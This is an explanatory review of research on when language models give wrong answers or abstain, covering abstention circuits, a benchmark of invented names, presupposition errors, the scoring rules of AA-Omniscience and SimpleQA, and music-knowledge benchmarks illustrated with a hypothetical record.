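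The components that promote answering and those that promote abstention are together called the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2 per cent of a model's components. In every model, answer-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones by more than two to one over the first 60 to 70 per cent of the layers, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favour of answering rose through roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then dropped sharply in the cases that ended in abstention. When the model answered instead, the correction came too late or was too weak.

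Amplifying each group showed how strong it was. The table gives average results when the team multiplied the components' output by up to three.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions leaning towards an answer | Answerable questions leaning towards abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

In tests with far stronger amplification, multiplying the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting components by a thousand still left the model leaning towards an answer on many unanswerable questions.

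Removing the answer-promoting components mostly made a model less cautious, the opposite of what their name suggests. Switches from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7 to 3.4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, and AUROC did fall by 0.17 on average without them. This fits the method, since the dials show which components help to separate the two kinds of question, not simply which way each one pushes. The evidence that correction comes late and is often too weak seems solid, but the picture of two opposing groups is probably too simple.

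Nguyen and colleagues also used the circuit to decide when to abstain. They trained a small network to estimate from the contributions of the circuit's components whether a question was answerable, and the model abstained when the estimate fell below a set threshold. The decision to answer or abstain was right 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent when it was based on the margin alone. Mistaken abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. A similar network using randomly chosen components did hardly better than the margin, so the choice of components matters. The advantage over HaMI, the best existing detector in the comparison, was only about two points.

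It is unclear how much of this applies to obscure records. The unanswerable questions either had no definitive answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. "Who issued 'Tin Harbour Lights'?" has an answer, but the model does not know it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that in five models a readout of the internal state separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but hardly distinguished the answerable questions that a model got right from those it got wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, the average readings were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. A system that abstains based on such a readout could let through most wrong answers about real records.

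Wording may also make unanswerable questions easier to spot. On the SelfAware question set, Wagner reached an AUROC of 0.87 using only the words in the question, without any language model. Nguyen and colleagues used SelfAware as one of two further tests of their network, so the network's success there may partly reflect the questions' wording.

### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

Invented names come closer to the problem of obscure records, because the question looks ordinary and only the name is unfamiliar. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a benchmark of 62,411 nonexistent terms and entities by recombining parts of real ones. For terms, they replaced about half the words with others, some of which were blends. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, they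 joined a common pattern to a more specific element from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner" or the title "You Are My Heart Places". They left out names of people.

They then searched for each candidate, in four capitalisation patterns, in Dolma, a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and other text. They discarded any candidate with an exact match. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, and the invented entities as plausible but less specific.

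Under this design, any reply that treats the thing as real is a hallucination, so nobody has to check individual facts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators on a sample of 120. Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate is the share of all replies that were not abstentions.

On the full benchmark, the average rate was 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9 per cent for Mistral 7B, 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two figures are low partly because those models abstained relatively often in general, even on common, real things. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 still contained false claims about something related.

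Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B also did worse than Llama 3 8B on most kinds of question.

The search cannot prove that something does not exist. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so it misses anything named later, and it could easily lack a record mentioned on only a few web pages. With so many invented names, a few accidental matches with real things would barely affect the averages, but an individual "hallucination" could be a correct answer about something obscure.

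The results do seem informative about rare real entities. Jung and Gonen found that, across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented entities had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on real ones that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, against 0.322 for common ones. Using internal evidence from the Polish models, Brzezinka could separate famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but obscure athletes from invented ones with only 0.70 to 0.82, so obscure real names resemble invented ones in these models. However, the correlation concerns how often models abstain, and an answer about a rare but real entity may still be right.

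### Questions that take existence for granted

The benchmark includes questions about whether a thing exists and questions that assume it does, such as when or where it was established. The table shows hallucination rates on a subset of about 1,000 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
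| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

In the replies it finished, GPT-OSS 20B almost always abstained or denied that the thing existed when asked directly, but it gave a place for two-thirds of the same kind of names. The difference is much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is reversed for Llama 3.1 8B on dates and places.

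The most likely reason for the general pattern is that a model can answer "Does X exist?" with an ordinary "no", but has to reject the premise of "Where was X established?" to avoid naming a place. People rarely ask where something was established unless it exists, so a model trained to predict ordinary text is likely to predict a place name next. The type of fact also matters. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning or uses lead to more invented answers than questions about dates because many more answers sound plausible.

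People make similar mistakes. Many who know that the ark was Noah's still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example to define a "semantic illusion", a confident error that disappears under some rewording of the question that adds no information. If no rewording helps, they call the error a confabulation and conclude that the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. An invented answer about a nonexistent festival resembles a semantic illusion if the same model says, when asked directly, that the festival does not exist.

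Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that models agreed with false claims more often when the request presupposed them more strongly. They turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. With reasoning switched on, the models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims on average, and 37 to 70 per cent at the most insistent level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points.

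Models often expressed doubt in these failures. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim, and in 57 per cent of them the reasoning expressed uncertainty. About 12 per cent contained fabricated evidence, almost always where the user had asked for an article. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tested 17 models on programming requests, found something similar. The models that hallucinated least tended to be those that most often warned of a problem before going ahead anyway, although this correlation was fairly weak.

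Instructing a model to check a question's premise before answering can make it challenge almost anything. Wagner tested this with real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions. Without the instruction, the models answered those as confidently as the sound ones. With it, a model contested sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57 per cent. When Wagner applied the instruction only to questions flagged by a readout of the model's internal state, the share of justified challenges tripled.

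Asking whether an obscure record exists before asking who issued it may therefore help with a model like GPT-OSS 20B, but the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that it would make little difference with that model. A denial is weak evidence that the record does not exist. A model that answered "no" to every such question would score perfectly on invented names, but it would also deny that "Tin Harbour Lights" exists.

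## How do benchmarks measure wrong answers and refusals to guess?

Most tests of factual knowledge use questions with real answers. Typically, a model answers a large set of short questions from memory, and a second model compares each reply with a reference answer. Researchers then compute several scores from the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

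### Writing the questions

The first version of AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *AA-Omniscience*.

The benchmark's questions came from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation. A system built on GPT-5 picked facts from these texts and turned each into a question with a single short answer, such as a name, number or date. It then revised or removed questions with more than one defensible answer. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also removed questions about the source rather than the subject, such as one asking for the date of the last change to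 the Python 3.13 documentation.

The question "Who released 'Tin Harbour Lights'?" would fail this check because the answer could be the duo, the label or a company that later reissued the record. "Which record label first issued the Ostler Twins' 1983 single 'Tin Harbour Lights'?" has only one answer, so the reference answer would be "Pellwick Records".

The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, in economically important fields, and the six domains account for 44 per cent of US wages. Because the team avoided trivia, the scores are only indirect evidence of how models answer questions about songs and record labels, which other tests cover.

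The model has no documents or tools during the test. The instructions ask for just the answer and add that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. They don't give the size of the penalty, which is one point per wrong answer. By the rule from the first section, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A model that abstained whenever that chance was below 80 per cent would follow the instructions equally well but would usually score lower.

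### Grading the replies

The grading model puts each reply into one of four categories. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the categories with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | It matches the reference answer |
| Partly correct | 25 | It is accurate but not precise enough |
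| Wrong | 28.0 | It contradicts the reference answer |
| Not attempted | The model is not certain of the value without checking a source | It gives no answer |

"Not attempted" is the test's term for an abstention, but the category also includes some replies that contain guesses. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it does not know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply counts as not attempted, and presumably it would even if both names were wrong.

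The grading instructions for the first version are somewhat inconsistent. They require numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, yet they accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. They treat 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. It is unclear how many grades this affected. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models, but they do not report how often it disagreed with the human graders.

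### SimpleQA and its correction

Much of this format comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. People wrote the questions and checked them by answering each other's, and OpenAI selected questions that were difficult for its GPT-4 models. The best model at launch, o1-preview, answered about 43 per cent correctly. OpenAI estimated that about 3 per cent of the questions had errors.

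Google researchers later found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, many near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics. In 2025 they published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 72.1 per cent on this set, up from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those results are a year old, so the best current models probably score higher.

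SimpleQA combines accuracy and caution in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages. One is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the other is the share of its attempted answers that are right. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + m).

Answering one more question raises a model's F-score, on average, if the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60 per cent therefore gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 30 per cent chance of being right. The SimpleQA paper also suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, and Jackson and colleagues adopted this for AA-Omniscience.

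### Different scores from the same replies

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number that are partly correct, i the number that are wrong (incorrect) and a the number of abstentions. AA-Omniscience has three main measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Partly correct answers have the same effect as abstentions on all three measures, so giving a vague answer instead of abstaining does not worsen a model's results.

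Suppose a benchmark asks two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 60 right, gets 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model B gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong, and abstains on 50. Neither gives a partly correct answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60/100 = 60% | 45/100 = 45% | A |
| Hallucination rate | 36/40 = 90% | 5/55 = 9% | B |
| Selective risk (wrong answers as a share of answers given) | 36/96 = 37.5% | 5/50 = 10% | B |
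| Net score | 60 − 36 = 24 | 45 − 5 = 40 | B |
| F-score | 120/196 = 61.2% | 90/150 = 60% | A |

Selective risk is the most useful figure for judging how far to trust an answer that one of these models has already given. More than a third of Model A's answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of Model B's. Model A's 90 per cent hallucination rate means that it almost always guesses when it does not know, though it is easy to misread the figure as nine wrong answers in ten.

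Which model has the higher net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Model A has 15 more right answers than Model B but 31 more wrong ones, so Model B scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 15/31 of a point, or about half a point. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty in a future version of their test, which would nearly tie the models, with 42 points for Model A and 42.5 for Model B.

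None of these measures shows whether Model B was right to abstain. It may have known none of the 50 answers, or it may have known 20 of them and been too cautious. To measure this over-abstention, researchers would have to make the model answer those questions and grade its answers.

### The lowest hallucination rate of all

MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, on a leaderboard for the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so it is unlikely to know many expert-level facts.

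A hallucination rate of 1 per cent means that 99 per cent of the replies that were not correct were abstentions or partly correct answers. If the model could answer very few questions even partly correctly, it must have abstained almost all the time. Suppose a model answers 2 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 988. Its hallucination rate is 10/998, or 1 per cent, although 10 of its 12 answers are wrong. Its accuracy is 0.2 per cent and its net score is −0.8.

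Cautious models also get relatively good net scores on very difficult tests. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that always abstained would get the full 5 per cent, a third of the points available for this test. A model that always guessed and was right half the time would get the same number of points.

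### Scores on the first version

Only three models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48 per cent, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5 at high effort was more accurate, at 39 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent, which works out at a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, knew far less and still did better. With an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, it had a net score of about −6. (The announcement gives its hallucination rate as 28 per cent in one place and 26 in another.)

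Rankings also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent at maximum effort, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the model guessing less. GPT-6 Astra at high effort later led the first version with a net score of 44.

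### The October 2026 revision

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. Models score 2 points lower on average than on the first version, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

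The table shows results for four leading models. The accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, three of the hallucination rates and all the net scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Tildes mark figures calculated from these with the formulas above. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy is 10 points below Carbon's.

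| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | ~4–5% | ~37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | ~69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered 20 more correctly and 20 more incorrectly than Argon. Fable 5.1 is probably more useful to someone who can check the answers, while Argon is much safer for someone who can't.

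A different penalty would change the order. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would lead. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with about 17, and both Claude models would score far below zero. Argon overtakes Carbon once the penalty exceeds about 4 points. These calculations assume that the models would give the same replies whatever the penalty, but their replies might change if the instructions stated the penalty.

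GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in these comparisons, ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the revised test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent at maximum effort in October. A model with that rate would need to answer about 69 per cent of the questions correctly to match Carbon's net score.

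### Argon's rate under Carbon's name

Some news reports understate Carbon's hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2 per cent for Carbon on the revised test. Artificial Analysis' own figures are 11 per cent for Carbon and 4 per cent for Argon, so the number probably belongs to Argon. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but its rate is the second lowest, after Argon's.

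The claim that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" is also a misreading of the measure, because the rate is calculated only over the questions that a model does not get right. By coincidence, Carbon did answer between 4 and 5 per cent of all questions wrongly.

Carbon's rate is higher than Argon's mainly because it gave about twice as many wrong answers. A small part of the difference comes from the formula. If Carbon had given as many wrong answers as Argon, its additional right answers would have raised the rate from 4 to 5 per cent, because they reduce the number of replies the formula divides by. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly, give no more wrong answers and still have a higher hallucination rate.

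### Difficult questions and the models that chose them

Filtering questions for difficulty makes differences between strong models easier to see, but the resulting scores do not describe ordinary use. A hallucination rate of 50 per cent on expert questions does not predict how often a model will guess when someone asks about a famous album.

The filter can also favour some models over others. Suppose that two models can each answer a random half of 1,000 questions. If the testers keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, it will score zero, while the second will still get about half of them right. Jackson and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering with models from many laboratories. Newer models were not used in the original filtering, so they do not have this disadvantage. This may explain some of the rise from 4.8 to 44 on the first version, but the rise is probably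 too large for this to be the main cause.

A related concern is that GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit OpenAI's models better than others, and suggest using several models to write future questions.

### Wrong reference answers and grading mistakes

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct reply counts as a hallucination. The effect on the hallucination rate grows as models improve. On a test where 2 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every answer would have an accuracy of 98 per cent and a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, because the only replies not marked correct would be those wrongly marked as false.

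Errors in the reference answers can also distort the measured hallucination rates of very cautious models. Argon gave only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. If 1 per cent of the reference answers were wrong and Argon answered half of those questions correctly, the faulty references would account for about a quarter of its apparent hallucinations. The revised test may have a lower share of wrong references, but a difference of one or two points between very low hallucination rates should not carry much weight.

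The choice of grader seems to matter less for the overall rankings. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched checks in its Intelligence Index to a newer grading model, and most models' scores changed by less than a point. Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, rising 2.7 points. Because the index averages several tests, scores on any single test could have changed more.

Chance also affects the net score. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found very little variation in it, so they run each model only once. But repeated runs use the same 3,000 questions, and a different set would give somewhat different results. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of the net score is about 1 point for Carbon and 1.4 for Opus 5.5. Carbon's 6-point lead is therefore fairly secure, but the order of the three models scoring between 46 and 48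 could easily change with a different set of questions.

### Questions that models have already seen

A model can also score well because its training text contained the test questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. SimpleQA is particularly at risk because OpenAI published the whole set. Artificial Analysis released only 10 per cent of the first version of its benchmark so that developers could not train on most of it.

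The revised version drops the previously published questions and has a new public sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Because the public questions were new, this mainly shows that they are representative of the full test. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public questions were probably in its training data.

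### Rates that share only a name

Hallucination rates from different tests often appear side by side, even though the tests measure different things. Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions without any tools and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of replies that were not correct. The European Broadcasting Union judged how AI assistants handled the news and found that they misrepresented news content in 45 per cent of cases. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, nevertheless used the broadcasters' finding to introduce a chart of Artificial Analysis' rates, and described the chart as showing what users encounter in practice.

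Jung and Gonen calculate their rates for invented names differently again, counting every reply that is not an abstention as a hallucination. Other tests differ even more. AbstentionBench includes questions that have no answer, and HalluHard covers longer conversations in which the model has to cite sources.

Different measures can give very different figures for the same set of replies. On the revised AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 17 per cent of all the questions and in about 21 per cent of the answers it gave, and its hallucination rate was 50 per cent.

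## How much do models know about songs, artists and record labels?

General models from 2024 and 2025 correctly answered between about a third and three-quarters of short factual questions about music. Most of the questions were about fairly well-documented artists, and hardly any were about record labels, so models would probably do worse on questions about a record like "Tin Harbour Lights".

### Why music facts are easy to mix up

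Musical names and titles follow no fixed pattern, and many refer to more than one thing. *A Benchmark and Robustness Study of In-Context-Learning with Large Language Models* (Hachmeier and Jäschke, 2024) gives the example of Queen, which is both a band and an album by Nicki Minaj. Similarly, a language model may take the one-word request "Africa" as a question about the continent when the user wants the song by Toto. In *Melo*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in a recommendation system they built for the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music.

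One song can also have many performers and more than one composer. The Beatles released "Yesterday" in 1965, and the group Tomcats covered it a year later. John Lennon and Paul McCartney are both credited as writers, so a question about "the composer" has two correct answers. Reissues can make the label ambiguous too. If Corran Records had put "Tin Harbour Lights" on a compilation in 1998, most web pages might list Corran as the label, and only an old discography would list Pellwick.

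New and obscure artists are even harder for models, because models learn rare facts less reliably. Hachmeier and Jäschke collected 100 artists whose first releases came out in 2024, including Veskraunghulthyr and the Green Buffalo Steak Ensemble. Few people have written about such acts, and a model whose training text ends in 2023 cannot have learned about these releases.

### Who recorded it first?

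Hachmeier and Jäschke used a volunteer-maintained database to test models' memory of cover songs. They asked two questions about each song, such as who originally performed "Yesterday" in 1965 and who wrote the song that Tomcats covered in 1966. A model passed if it got both right. The result was partial if it got one right or if either answer named an artist who had covered the song, and otherwise the model failed.

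The shares below are calculated from the number of song titles in each group.

| Model | Both right | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| FireFunction-v2 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Outright failures were rare, but no model got both answers right for more than half of the titles. The partial group includes a typical music error, naming someone who recorded the song but not first. A reader who looks up the song and finds a recording by that artist may conclude that the answer was right. The figures do not show how common this error was, because the same group includes songs for which the model got only one answer right. The marking was also lenient, since naming either Lennon or McCartney was enough. The songs were mostly Western popular music, and all of them had been covered.

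A model can also miss a user's mention of a song because it lacks information about that song. The study's main task was to pick out song titles and artists from the names of YouTube videos. GPT-4o-mini found 85 per cent of the titles when it had passed the memory test for the song and 61 per cent when it had failed. It made many more errors still on artists who first appeared after its training data ended.

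### Short questions and a model trained on music

Of these tests, MusicSimpleQA is the most like ordinary entity lookup, because the model has to produce a short answer itself. Tian, Mao and colleagues (*MuCPT*, 2025) wrote its 500 questions, 300 about currently popular artists and 200 spread evenly across levels of popularity. They compared four general models with a version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had trained further on 40 billion tokens of text about music, half from a public web collection and half from articles and comments on the Chinese platform WeChat.

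| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with music training | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.0% |

The extra training more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-32B. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 44 per cent after ordinary training on the music text, which is better than Qwen2.5-32B did without the extra training. The smaller model reached 53 per cent with a method that gives less weight to irrelevant passages. For example, one article in the collection discusses Shakira's song "Try Everything" and ends by inviting readers to scan a QR code. A second model, trained only on high-quality music text, predicts the invitation poorly, so those words count for less in training.

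The type of text mattered too. With the same amount of training, a small model scored 46 per cent after learning from the WeChat text, 37 per cent after the music pages in the web collection, and 29 per cent after general text about film and entertainment. The general models could therefore have learned much of what they lacked from existing text. But Tian and colleagues assembled both the training text and the test, so the questions may suit that text unusually well.

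The music model's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is only 11 questions, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, including its own. The overall scores combine popular and less popular artists, so GPT-4o's 66 per cent could come from 90 per cent on the popular artists and 31 per cent on the rest.

### Five hundred artists from 163 countries

Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025) covered a wider range of artists in *ArtistMus*. They chose 500 from Wikipedia, giving priority to countries with few artists in the collection, such as Mauritius and Senegal. GPT-4o wrote two multiple-choice questions about each artist from a section of the artist's Wikipedia page, and people checked the final set. One is factual, such as what vocal range the Swedish singer Robyn has (soprano), and the other requires some interpretation, such as how her approach to music changed while she was writing the album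 *Honey*.

GPT-4o answered 67.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly without any documents, and Llama 3 8B answered 39.0 per cent. With four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25 per cent by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the others, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4 × accuracy − 1)/3.

On this estimate, GPT-4o knew roughly 57 per cent of the facts and Llama 3 8B roughly 19 per cent. Even these figures may be too high, because a model that can rule out one or two options will guess better than chance.

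The interpretive questions seem to measure knowledge poorly. Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, got 75 per cent of them right but only 31 per cent of the factual ones, so many answers can probably be guessed from the wording of the options.

### What a music encyclopedia adds

Kwon and colleagues also gave the models passages from Wikipedia. Their system searched 3.2 million passages from 144,000 music-related pages for words in the question and added the four best matches to the model's input. In another test, a second model reordered the search results to put the most relevant passages first. The table shows the share of factual questions that each model got right.

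| Model | No documents | With search | With search and reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| ChatMusician | 26.8% | 32.4% | 36.4% |

Given documents, an 8-billion-parameter model did far better than GPT-4o did from memory. ChatMusician, a model trained specifically on music, scored close to chance without documents, largely because it often failed to follow the instructions.

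The questions came from the same Wikipedia pages that the system searched, so the answer was almost always there. In *MUST-RAG* (2025), Kwon, Doh and Nam's earlier version of this work, search raised Llama 3.1 8B's factual score from 39.0 to 82.0 per cent. When the model received the passage behind each question, it scored 97.8 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from the search. Matching exact words also worked much better than looking for passages with a similar meaning (82 against 58 per cent with short passages). That makes sense for questions about names, since a passage about a similar artist wouldn't answer them.

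The gain was much smaller on questions from another reference work. TrustMus, from *The Role of Large Language Models in Musicology* (Ramoneda, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2024), is a set of 400 multiple-choice questions based on the *Grove* music dictionary. Searching the Wikipedia passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score from 35.8 to 40.8 per cent, but its score on the 100 questions about people fell from 36 to 33 per cent. Searching Wikipedia may therefore help little with questions about records that only specialist discographies cover.

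Training on questions and answers helped much less than training on documents. When Kwon and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 question-answer pairs from their Wikipedia collection, its factual score rose by one point. Even on artists who appeared in the training questions, it rose only from 40.0 to 41.2 per cent. The much larger gain in the MuCPT experiment came from billions of words of running text.

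The TrustMus benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, at 58.75 per cent, followed by Mixtral at 40.5 per cent. Scores are low partly because Ramoneda and colleagues removed the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, 67.4 per cent of the candidates, as too easy. Llama 3 8B scored 32.75 per cent on the final set, and they acknowledge that the filtering makes comparisons with the Llama 3 models unfair.

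### Correct answers with no artist behind them

A model can correctly answer "yes" to a question about a song without knowing who sang it. The music part of *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used 1,500 songs, with questions such as whether any artist or group sang a song titled "Day After Day" in 1971. The right answer is yes, and the explanation should name Badfinger. Models could also reply that they were unsure. The table gives results for all 1,500 songs as shares of all replies.

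| Model | Correct "yes" | Correct "yes" that also names the artist | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 36% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini Pro | 51% | 11% | 2% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 26% | 37% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 6% | 50% | 28% |

These models are long out of date, but the gap between the first two columns suggests that tests can overstate what a model knows when they let it choose an answer instead of producing one. Gemini Pro chose the right answer for half the songs but named the artist for only about one in nine. Some explanations may have left out a name that the model could have given, so the second column probably understates what the models knew.

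Before the test, Oh and colleagues asked each model whether it knew each song, giving the artist's name in the question. Gemini Pro answered yes for 1,359 of the 1,500 songs. When later asked to explain its answers about those songs, it named the right artist for only 14 per cent. Confirming an artist's name, such as Badfinger for "Day After Day", is evidently much easier than supplying it.

The wording of the question also affected abstention. GPT-4 gave an unsure answer for 5 per cent of the songs when asked whether such an artist existed, but for 59 per cent of the same songs when asked whether it was true that there was no such artist. The songs' obscurity therefore cannot explain the difference.

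### What these scores leave out

None of these tests gives a good estimate of how often a model will invent a record label. In a multiple-choice test, the model can't make up a label because it has to choose from a list. MusicSimpleQA asks for a free answer but reports only accuracy, so "I don't know" counts the same as a false name. DeepSeek-V3 failed to give the right answer to about 123 of the 500 questions, but the score can't be used to tell how many of those were false answers and how many were abstentions.

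There are also few questions about record labels. ERBench's song data contain the title, artist, year and genre, but not the label, and the cover-song test includes questions only about performers and composers. ArtistMus has questions about careers and discographies but no separate score for labels. The closest evidence is the high error rate for relations in the FactNet test, but that test was not specific to music.

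The scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current models probably do better, since scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen, but that test covers many subjects besides music.

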